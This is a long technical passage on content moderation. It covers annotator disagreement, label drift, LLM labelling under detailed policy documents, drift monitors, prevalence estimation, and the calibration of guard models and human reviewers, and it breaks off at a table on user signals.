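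Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction annotators have to make. For *HateBR* (2021), a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, pairs of annotators reached an average kappa of 0.75 on whether a comment was offensive, but only 0.47 on how offensive it was.

### Who does the labelling

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and had them rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. For the five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, the raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and those who believed that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). Black raters gave an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, which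 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

Fifteen posts is a small sample, so the researchers also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations were in the same direction, but fewer were statistically significant.

An operator could not correct for these differences by treating some annotators as generally lenient, because more conservative raters were less likely to find the anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. The content of the posts also matters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators further to the right applied the label "hate speech" slightly more often than others to posts about US elections. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave their raters no definition of toxicity, so a detailed policy might narrow the gaps.

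For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 US raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. About 33% of the remaining ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

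Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Some of this gap comes from using a majority vote, because a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the other raters had never learned.

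*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports only a weak link between ratings and demographics in DICES, where agreement was 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that gender and race helped explain polarised ratings across four datasets, including both parts of DICES. The two results are compatible, since a large dataset can reveal a consistent effect that is too small to predict how any one person will rate an item.

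Other recent work links disagreement to annotators' values and training. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and personal rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, though they cost more to collect. Its own analysis found that culture mattered even in safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed about a chatbot's answers because they held different professional norms.

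An operator also cannot assume that members of a targeted group will be the strictest judges. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men, and the gap barely changed when the researchers excluded images related to sex and gender.

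### A new pool with the same opinions

These differences mean that a label can change when the operator hires different people. Suppose 80% of annotators in country X consider a certain post hateful and 30% in country Y do. If 60% of the workforce is in X, the expected share of "hate" votes is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60,

and the majority label is "hate". The operator then moves work to a cheaper office, so that only 30% of annotators are in X. The share falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the label becomes "harmless", although no individual has changed their mind. This is label drift too.

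Few operators can afford to have every annotator label a post. If a share p of annotators would label it "hate", a panel of three has a p³ + 3p²(1 − p) chance of a "hate" majority, which is 65% for the old workforce and 43% for the new one. Two panels drawn from the old workforce would give the post different labels 46% of the time. A single flipped label is therefore no evidence of drift, and the operator has to look at many items before attributing changed labels to the move to the new workforce.

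Hate speech labels can differ by the annotator's country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between annotators from different English-speaking countries with agreement between randomly formed groups, repeating the random division 100,000 times. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups, so individual variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

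### One annotator over time

Even a stable workforce may change its standards when the mix of material changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other group, this share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had not changed.

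The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer and when the drop was sudden. It also persisted when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though the money weakened it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

In another experiment, students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In a further one, they acted as members of an ethics committee and decided whether to approve proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This experiment comes closest to moderation because students applied a norm to written text, but none of the seven experiments used a moderation task. The samples were also small, with 21 to 91 students in each dot experiment.

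If a moderation classifier automatically removes obvious hate speech, reviewers see fewer clear cases and may start to mark milder comments as hate. A classifier trained on their decisions would then be stricter.

However, many experiments have found the opposite: people who search for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one and miss more of them (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *When experience does not promote expertise* describes this problem in security professionals who check for fake IDs.

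Feedback may determine whether people become more or less willing to report something when it is rare. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they learned after each answer whether they had been right, they were more reluctant to report disease when it was rare, and this reluctance carried over into the next set of pictures. Without feedback the reluctance disappeared, and a slight shift in the other direction was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, also treats feedback as a possible explanation for the two opposite effects.

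If the same holds for moderation, annotators who seldom learn whether their labels were right might widen the category, and those whom a supervisor constantly corrects might narrow it. An operator could try to avoid both effects by keeping the share of clear violations in the queue constant, but it would have to pay people to label posts whose correct labels it already knows.

Annotators can disagree with one another, and with their own earlier labels, even when the material hasn't changed. In one of its four language tasks, *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) had crowdworkers label 50 comments as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who completed both rounds gave the same label again for 74.4% of the comments and agreed with one another on 68.3%. The researchers had chosen comments on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures would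 probably be higher for typical comments.

These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Suppose annotator i calls a comment offensive with probability p_i on each occasion, and each answer is independent of the others. Annotator i then contradicts their own label with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). For two annotators i and k, a little algebra gives

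P(i and k disagree) = average self-disagreement of i and k + (p_i − p_k)².

In the experiment, people contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the comments and each other on 31.7%. By this estimate, inconsistency within individuals would account for about four fifths of the disagreement between them. The estimate doesn't adjust for memory, which makes people look more consistent, or for any real change of mind during the two weeks.

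Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's self-consistency could also help classify individual items. An item should be a matter of opinion if annotators disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves, and ambiguous if they are also inconsistent with themselves. But when two researchers classified the items by hand, their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement scores, and the two often disagreed with each other. The method may still help with a whole dataset, but few people collect the repeated labels it requires. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported self-consistency among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

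Time of day, fatigue and item order may also affect labels, but the evidence here comes from outside moderation. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical figure in research papers, including 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeats, and the other did so for 67. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase looks more like a change in the annotator's standard between days than an effect of gradual tiredness.

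*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled texts by sentiment. They repeated the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The researchers interpreted this as labelling without much thought, although runs also lengthen when one label becomes more frequent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some people became noticeably more or less accurate while labelling 200 images in sequence, which matters to any operator that routes cases to whoever has been most accurate.

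### A rulebook, a distribution or a jury

Operators can respond to disagreement by writing stricter rules, by recording the disagreement, or by deciding whose judgement should count.

Annotators given a detailed rulebook are supposed to set aside their own opinions and apply the text. Röttger and colleagues (2022) called this prescriptive annotation, in contrast to descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that written criteria for toxic language raised agreement between annotators. But labels made with the criteria agreed poorly with labels made without them, even less than the labels made without criteria agreed with each other. The criteria had apparently changed what people were judging. An operator who introduces a rulebook should therefore expect many labels to change at once, and should not treat old and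 new labels as interchangeable.

Keeping the whole distribution of ratings avoids treating minority ratings as errors. Bielik Guard's developers did this by training their classifier on the share of volunteers who objected to a text. Chew and colleagues suggest first checking where the disagreement comes from. Combining the ratings into one label makes sense if some items confuse everybody, but it discards information if the disagreement follows stable differences between people.

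In a distribution, a share of 0.5 may mean that two camps firmly disagree or that everyone is guessing, and only repeated labels from the same people can distinguish the two. The share depends on the pool of annotators, so in the example above it would still fall from 0.60 to 0.45 when the work moved. A distribution also requires many ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliably attributing polarisation to particular groups takes up to 20 annotators per comment, whereas many datasets have three to five. The operator still has to choose the share at which to remove a post.

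With jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the operator makes that choice by deciding which people to represent. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The operator then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six people from country X and six from country Y, and the system combines their predicted votes. With the percentages above, the votes would average 0.55 and the system would label the post hateful, regardless of where the actual annotators worked.

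The main advantage is that the operator has to state openly whose views it counts, which otherwise depends on who happens to be hired. But the votes are predicted from past labels, so they go out of date when people change their minds. The weak demographic signal in DICES also suggests that age, gender and ethnicity alone would not predict individual votes very well. Someone still has to justify the jury's composition, too. People from the targeted group have an obvious claim to be heard, but *ModelCitizens* shows that giving them more seats could lower the toxicity rating for some groups and raise it for others.

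### Labels from a long written definition

Language models have made the rulebook more practical, because they can reread hundreds of lines of rules for every item. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this in May at Cisco. They wrote a long document for each category of harm, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. Language models helped draft and revise the documents, but people decided what each category should cover.

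The researchers gave the same documents to human annotators and to three models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and compared their labels on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three raters did not all agree about whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
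| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is about two conversations in the actual sample. The difference for non-violent crime is large, and much of it probably comes from the document's rule that piracy is a crime. Three of the four annotators did not flag piracy in about 100 cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free.

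Berlin and Swanda also compared a one-paragraph definition with the full document on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when given the paragraph, and in 1.0 when given the full document. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the figure fell from 22.9 to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. For the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, it fell from 40.4 to 5.9.

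Some of this improvement may occur because the models flag so few conversations. The harassment document requires every element to be clearly present before a model flags a conversation, and as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under it. Models that flag almost nothing will rarely disagree, which is also why Ana and Ben agreed on 94% of their comments.

The researchers ran each model only once per conversation, so they did not measure how often a model disagrees with itself. They argue that a model cannot disagree with itself more than with other models. The formula for disagreement between annotators supports this for the average of any two models. If repeated runs are independent, the average rate at which the two models disagree with themselves cannot exceed the rate at which they disagree with each other.

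Raters can follow a text consistently and still be wrong. For example, the first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on that version had an F1 score of 0.47 and missed 26 of the conversations that the reference labels marked as harassment, or 65%. Seventeen of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Four human annotators unanimously called 23 of the 26 harassment. If one accepts their judgement, a model that applied the first version perfectly would have been consistently wrong about these cases. After several revisions, F1 rose to 0.65 and the share of missed harassment fell to 48%.

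Berlin and Swanda look for faults in a document by examining conversations on which models from different companies disagree. This method finds passages that the models interpret differently, but it can't find a mistake that all of them follow or an omission that all of them fill in the same way. For example, the hate speech document did not mention genocide denial. The researchers describe this gap when discussing a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. One of four human annotators had flagged the request. If the operator had dropped the human annotators because they disagreed too often, it would have lost that warning.

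The piracy cases are harder to judge. The three annotators who let them pass were wrong under the written rule, and Berlin and Swanda treat them as having replaced the rule with intuition. But if most people who have read a rule still don't think it should cover downloading a film, the operator may want to reconsider the rule. Agreement figures can't show whether the rule should change, because they measure how faithfully raters apply it, not whether it describes the harm the operator wants to prevent.

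A consistent mistake can also do more damage in training than random slips do. If annotators flip each label at random with probability e, and the true probability of a violation is q, a classifier trained on enough of their labels learns the score

e + (1 − 2e)q.

If raters mislabel posts at random, with the same error rate e for every post, the classifier still ranks posts in the right order as long as e is below one half, and the operator can correct the threshold. If every rater follows a rule that wrongly exempts defamation of politicians, the classifier learns to give those posts low scores, and no single threshold will catch them without also flagging many harmless posts. To find such errors, an operator could ask some people to judge harm without seeing the rulebook, then read the cases where they agree with each other but not with the rulebook.

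## Detecting drift and recalibrating with fresh labels

Relabelling an old archive can show why labels changed, but it is slow and expensive. Operators need cheaper, more frequent checks to decide when it is worth the money. Each of the usual checks misses some kinds of change.

| Check | What the operator does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Compares today's scores with those from an earlier period | New content, a change in prevalence, a software update | A new rule or meaning that leaves the scores unchanged |
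| Anchor set | Rescores and relabels a fixed set of items at intervals | Changes in software, rules or annotators | New topics, a change in prevalence |
| Random audit sample | Labels items drawn by chance from all content, whatever their score | Changes in prevalence, precision and recall | The cause of a change, small changes in rare violations |
| Time-ordered test | Scores newly labelled items before training on them | Worse performance on recent content | Whether the content, the rules or the annotators changed |

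### What the checks miss in practice

Comparing score distributions requires no labels, so an operator can do it every hour. But the comparison can miss a policy change, because scores depend only on the content and the software. On the day after Meta began to allow allegations of mental illness based on sexual orientation, an unchanged classifier would have produced much the same scores as the day before, even though some of them would have been wrong under the new policy.

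In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested seven monitors on comments from news sites. They trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments and compared its results on a reference sample with those on 6,500 comments from 2017. A monitor that compares the letter sequences in old and new comments measured a distance of 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. The average score and the share of flagged comments barely changed. Yet the share of comments that annotators had marked as attacks on someone's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points.

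Xin and colleagues conclude that general monitors can miss a shift in harm. In their tests, only the three monitors that used human labels raised an alarm; the other four used only text and scores. Monitors without labels can still catch larger changes. When the researchers moved a classifier to a dataset of hate speech written to fool such systems, all three score-based monitors raised an alarm. The letter-sequence monitor reached only 0.28, so its alarm level was probably too high to be useful.

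*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's anchor set, called a golden set. Policy specialists label its items, and the company keeps every version. Engineers periodically run the same model and prompt on the same version. Because the items and labels haven't changed, a significantly different result points to a technical fault. Engineers also test the model on the newest items to see how well it handles new content. After a policy change, the specialists relabel the whole set, and the company counts how many items changed class.

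An anchor set like this can't measure prevalence, because its makers fill it with rare and borderline cases. It can also be misleading about how useful a classifier is. On Pinterest's set of adult content, which is about half violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was only 0.5 points below a single non-expert reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher. On a service where 1% of posts are violations, wrongly flagged posts would far outnumber correctly flagged ones.

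Random audit samples measure prevalence. Facebook (2019) described estimating it by labelling a sample of the content that people had seen. A random sample also avoids the problem of selective labels because it includes low-scoring posts that nobody would otherwise review. A time-ordered test has this advantage only if its new labels come from a random sample. If they come from the review queue, the test can't show how many violations fell below the review threshold.

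### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Random audits take time, so it is tempting to estimate prevalence from the share of posts that the classifier flags. Call this flag rate q. Flagged posts are either violations that the classifier catches or harmless posts that it flags by mistake, so with recall R, false positive rate F and prevalence π,

q = Rπ + F(1 − π).

Rearranging gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F).

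Suppose a classifier flags 3% of posts, and an older test measured its recall at 0.90 and its false positive rate at 0.02. The estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. If people have since adopted new slang and recall has fallen to 0.60, the same flag rate implies a prevalence of (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 1.7%.

| Per 100,000 posts | Recall still 0.90 | Recall now 0.60 |
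|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,136 | 1,724 |
| Violations flagged | 1,023 | 1,034 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,977 | 1,966 |
| Violations missed | 113 | 690 |

The operator can't tell from unlabelled data which column is true, because both produce 3,000 flagged posts. Other combinations also fit. For example, prevalence could be exactly 1% and recall still 0.90 if the false positive rate had risen from 2% to 2.1%.

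Labelling the flagged posts would not help much either, since precision is about 34% in both columns. The two cases differ in the 97,000 posts that the classifier did not flag. Annotators who label a random 2,000 of these should find about two violations if recall is still 0.90 and about 14 if it has fallen to 0.60. A fairly small audit can therefore distinguish the two cases, which no amount of unlabelled data could do.

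Lipton and colleagues extend the estimate to any number of classes. They use old labelled data to build a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each label to items of each true class. They then measure how often it assigns each label to new, unlabelled items, and solve a system of linear equations for the true class shares. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, this only requires recall and the false positive rate to differ. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies errors.

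The method assumes label shift, which means that each class still looks the same as before. Lipton and colleagues point out that the new shares can't be estimated without some assumption about what has stayed the same. They show that, under label shift, the class shares have changed if and only if the shares of predicted labels have changed, so the operator can detect a change with a simple statistical test. When new slang changes what violations look like, the assumption fails, but the formula still gives 1.1% with no sign that anything is wrong.

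### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

If an audit shows that prevalence really has changed and that recall and the false positive rate have not, the operator can correct the scores without retraining. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

For a classifier that was well calibrated at a prevalence of 1%, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that a post is a violation. If prevalence falls to 0.2%, the correction multiplies these odds by about 0.198, which gives 0.79. The probability of a violation is then 0.79 / 1.79, or about 0.44, so a post with this score is now more likely to be harmless.

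The correction keeps all posts in the same order, so its effect depends on the threshold. An operator who wants to remove posts only when they are at least 80% likely to be violations would have to raise the threshold on the old scores from 0.80 to about 0.95, which would lower recall. The correction also can't fix a classifier that misses new slang, because it adjusts every score by the same rule, while only the posts with the slang need higher scores.

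### Measuring and repairing calibration

When the relation between scores and violations has changed in some other way, the operator needs fresh labels to relearn it. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is a common measure of the problem. This invented sample of 10,000 labelled posts has only two confidence groups, each weighted by its share of the posts.

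| Classifier's answer | Posts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Violation | 100 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.005 |

The total looks excellent at about 0.01, or 1%, even though the classifier flagged 100 posts with 90% confidence and only 40 of them are violations. When violations are rare, the many easy harmless posts hide errors in the scores that lead to removals, so it makes sense to report the gap for flagged posts separately.

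Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised a simple repair called temperature scaling. For a classifier with two classes, it has three steps:

1. Convert each score s into log odds, z = log[s / (1 − s)].
2. Divide z by a positive number T, the temperature, and convert the result back into a score, 1 / [1 + exp(−z/T)].
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples outside the training data, using the same loss that trains the classifier.

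A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85. The order of the posts does not change, but the operator has to adjust the threshold. An old threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.75 on the new scale. If the operator left it at 0.95, the system would act only on posts that used to score above 0.9996.

Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so no temperature can turn 0.80 into 0.44. An older method, Platt scaling, can do this because it replaces z with az + b and learns both a and b. The factor a is equivalent to 1/T, and b shifts all the log odds by the same amount, as the prevalence correction does. In the example above, b would be log 0.198, or about −1.62.

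Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the error. It finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever giving a higher score a lower probability. Suppose annotators label four equal-sized groups of posts, ordered from lowest to highest score, and find that 1%, 6%, 4% and 30% are violations. The fall from 6% to 4% breaks the rule, so the method merges the two middle groups and gives both a probability of 5%. Isotonic regression can repair distortions that a single temperature can't, but it needs enough violations at every level of the score, and it discards the order of posts within a step.

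Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually worked better than isotonic regression. For one image classifier, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 5.0%. A method with about ten thousand parameters raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small labelled sample. On two film review datasets, isotonic regression was slightly better than temperature scaling. All these tests assumed that the labelled sample came from the same distribution as the later data, so an operator has to fit the correction again after drift.

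### Calibration results for guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested how well such repairs carry over to new data. They fitted a temperature for each guard model on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, as an operator without labels from its own service might. The improvements were mostly small. For prompts, average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for the first version of Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard for responses, average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

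They also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration measures the guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank message and corrects its other scores for that bias. This helped most of the guards on prompts, but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the guard's average score on a batch of unlabelled messages, and raised WildGuard's ECE to 21.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the share of unsafe messages varies across the datasets. A high average score for "unsafe" may mean that the guard overestimates the risk or that the messages really are harmful, and the flag rate has the same ambiguity.

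Changing the chatbot may also require recalibrating the guard. On responses to jailbreak attempts, the first Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.5% for Llama 2's responses but 49.4% for Solar's.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is a broader comparison of six general-purpose language models and four guard models, all tested on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models are older open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current ones. All six were overconfident, with ECE ranging from 12.6% to 36.8%. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

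These gains are far larger than those Liu and colleagues obtained. The models differ, but a likely reason is that Hu's labelled examples came from the same mix of benchmarks as the test items. An operator should therefore fit the temperature on labels from its own service. A temperature fitted on Hu's items would not suit real traffic because half of those items are harmful, so the operator would also have to correct for the prevalence of harmful content.

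Better calibration does not improve a model's decisions. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE of the six models but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Hu also measured how much it would help to send human reviewers the half of the items on which a model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining items was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% on all items, but still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures, since it doesn't change which items rank as least confident.

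On average, the dedicated guards had lower false positive rates than the general-purpose models. They were also better calibrated, with an average ECE of 13% against 20.5% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses come from a difference in rules, which recalibration cannot fix.

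### How many labels a recalibration needs

For rare violations, the precision of an audit depends almost entirely on how many violations it finds. To estimate a prevalence π to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, an operator needs a simple random sample of about

n = (1.96 / r)² / π.

A margin of 20% requires about 96 violations. To find that many, annotators would have to label roughly 9,600 posts at a prevalence of 1% and 48,000 at 0.2%.

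The uncertainty carries over to the corrected scores. Suppose the operator finds 20 violations in 10,000 posts and uses this estimate of 0.2% to correct a score of 0.80. The corrected score is 0.44, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 0.34 to 0.55 plausible. With 100 violations in 50,000 posts, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.49. For very rare violations, Meta reports only an upper limit on prevalence. For example, if annotators find no violations in 10,000 randomly chosen posts, the operator can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 0.03%, but can't tell how far below.

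Learning a new relation between scores and violations takes more labels. Hu estimated temperatures from about 700 labelled items, of which around 350 were harmful. Collecting 350 violations by simple random sampling would take about 35,000 labels at a prevalence of 1% and 175,000 at 0.2%. Fitting a single temperature may require fewer violations, but isotonic regression needs them across the whole range of scores.

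An operator can reduce the cost by sampling risky posts more often and then correcting for it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. A post's chance of selection, p, is roughly proportional to its number of views, C, times a classifier's risk score. Every post that someone viewed has some chance of selection. With y = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violations is

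Σ (C × y / p) / Σ (C / p).

Dividing by p cancels the oversampling. A post with a risk score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.90, because it was much less likely to be selected relative to its views.

For three policy areas, this method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as labelling 3.4 times as many posts would. But giving the risk scores too much weight can widen the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, it became 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores, because a few low-scoring posts dominated the estimate.

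The method also tolerates drift in the classifier that chooses the sample. In a simulation with much less informative risk scores, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The classifier affects only which posts get labeled, and the formula accounts for that.

Pinterest samples 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day, depending on the policy area. It can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence by comparing weekly averages, but it does not disclose the prevalence itself. Few operators could afford to have people label that many posts. Pinterest uses a language model instead, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%.

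When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can make the estimate much too high. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of views of harmless content, about half of the views it marks as violations are harmless. Missed violations affect the estimate less, since a labeller with 90% recall lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to limit false positives. It can also correct the estimate with the prevalence formula given above, using the labeller's error rates in place of the classifier's.

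This correction needs reliable error rates, so human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample. When measured prevalence suddenly changes, Pinterest first has the model label the same posts again and asks specialists to check the violations that affect the estimate most. To check human labels, Meta may have two people label an item and ask a third to settle any disagreement.

Another way to save labels is to reuse them. Xu and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, divide content into bands by score and use a labelled sample to estimate the share of content in each band that violates policy. They can then estimate prevalence in later experiments from the scores alone. This works well for comparing two versions of a product over a short period. Over longer periods, label shift and concept drift can change these shares, and the operator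 then has to label a new sample.

### Retraining after an alarm

If the classifier now ranks new violations below harmless posts, the operator has to retrain it rather than just recalibrate it. Xin and colleagues tested whether 800 chosen examples would be enough for retraining. Of these, 35% were toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% were likely misses that involved attacks on identity, 25% were harmless comments that it was likely to flag, and 15% were the comments it was most uncertain about.

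On the news comments, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% and accuracy from 81.5% to 83.3%. On the hate speech dataset, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2% and accuracy from 55.7% to 60.1%. Part of the recall gain on the hate speech dataset came from flagging more content overall, since the reported figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%.

The researchers also retrained the classifier on 800 random examples, half of them toxic, and concluded that the examples they had selected worked better. But the figures for this comparison are inconsistent. The share of all comments that are toxic but missed must equal the share that are toxic times one minus recall. This implies that half of the news comments in the test were toxic for the original classifier and the one retrained on selected examples, but only a third for the one retrained on random examples. The researchers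 may have tested the classifiers on different mixes of comments or made a mistake in the table, so the comparison is not reliable.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement over the original classifier came from the new examples, because the retrained classifiers got thresholds fitted to the new data while the original kept its old one. Testing the original with a new threshold would show how much the retraining added. The method also needed more than 800 labels, because the researchers had to know which comments were toxic to find the ones the classifier missed. In the hate speech test, they drew on 3,000 labelled comments and used half of them only to set the threshold.

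### Deferring to reviewers whose accuracy changes

Calibrated scores also help an operator decide which cases to send to human reviewers. If the classifier is 85% confident about a post, it makes sense to defer to a reviewer who would be right 90% of the time, but not to one who would be right 80% of the time. An overconfident classifier would keep cases that the reviewer would have judged better. The decision may also depend on the time of day, since the same reviewer's accuracy may fall from 90% in the morning to 80% by late afternoon.

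*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* proposes a system that accounts for changes in reviewers' accuracy. A neural network assigns each case to the classifier or the reviewer, based on the case itself and whether the reviewer was right on earlier ones. The hate speech experiment used 24,783 tweets, divided into sequences of ten, and simulated reviewers. One reviewer got steadily worse, another improved before tiring, and a third improved with practice.

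| Simulated reviewer | Accuracy when deferral ignores time | Accuracy with the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Improvement, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The gains are modest, and the researchers have not tested the system with real moderators. Each simulated reviewer's chance of being right depended only on the tweet's position in the sequence, whereas real reviewers also find some posts harder than others. Another task provides some evidence from real people. When the researchers replayed three annotators' earlier answers for images, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

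The system mostly relied on patterns it had learned in training rather than on recent feedback. In the image experiment, withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped in a way that was new to the system. But the system gets feedback on a reviewer only from the cases it defers to her, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that she has recovered. The researchers suggest deferring some cases just to collect this information.

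Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each of these cases, and the method assumes that this answer does not change. If a rule changes and the operator still checks decisions against the old labels, a reviewer who applies the new rule correctly will seem to have become less accurate. The system will then send more of her cases to a classifier that still follows the old rule.

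## What clicks and complaints reveal about harmful content

Users constantly click, hide, report and appeal, and operators can use these actions as a cheap substitute for careful labels. But each action comes from a particular user who saw particular items and seldom gives a reason.

| Signal | Who produces it | About which items | Common reasons | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
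| Click, comment, share, long look | Viewers, especially very active ones | Items that the ranking system chose to show | Interest, agreement, anger, curiosity | Nobody saw the item, or people read it and moved on |
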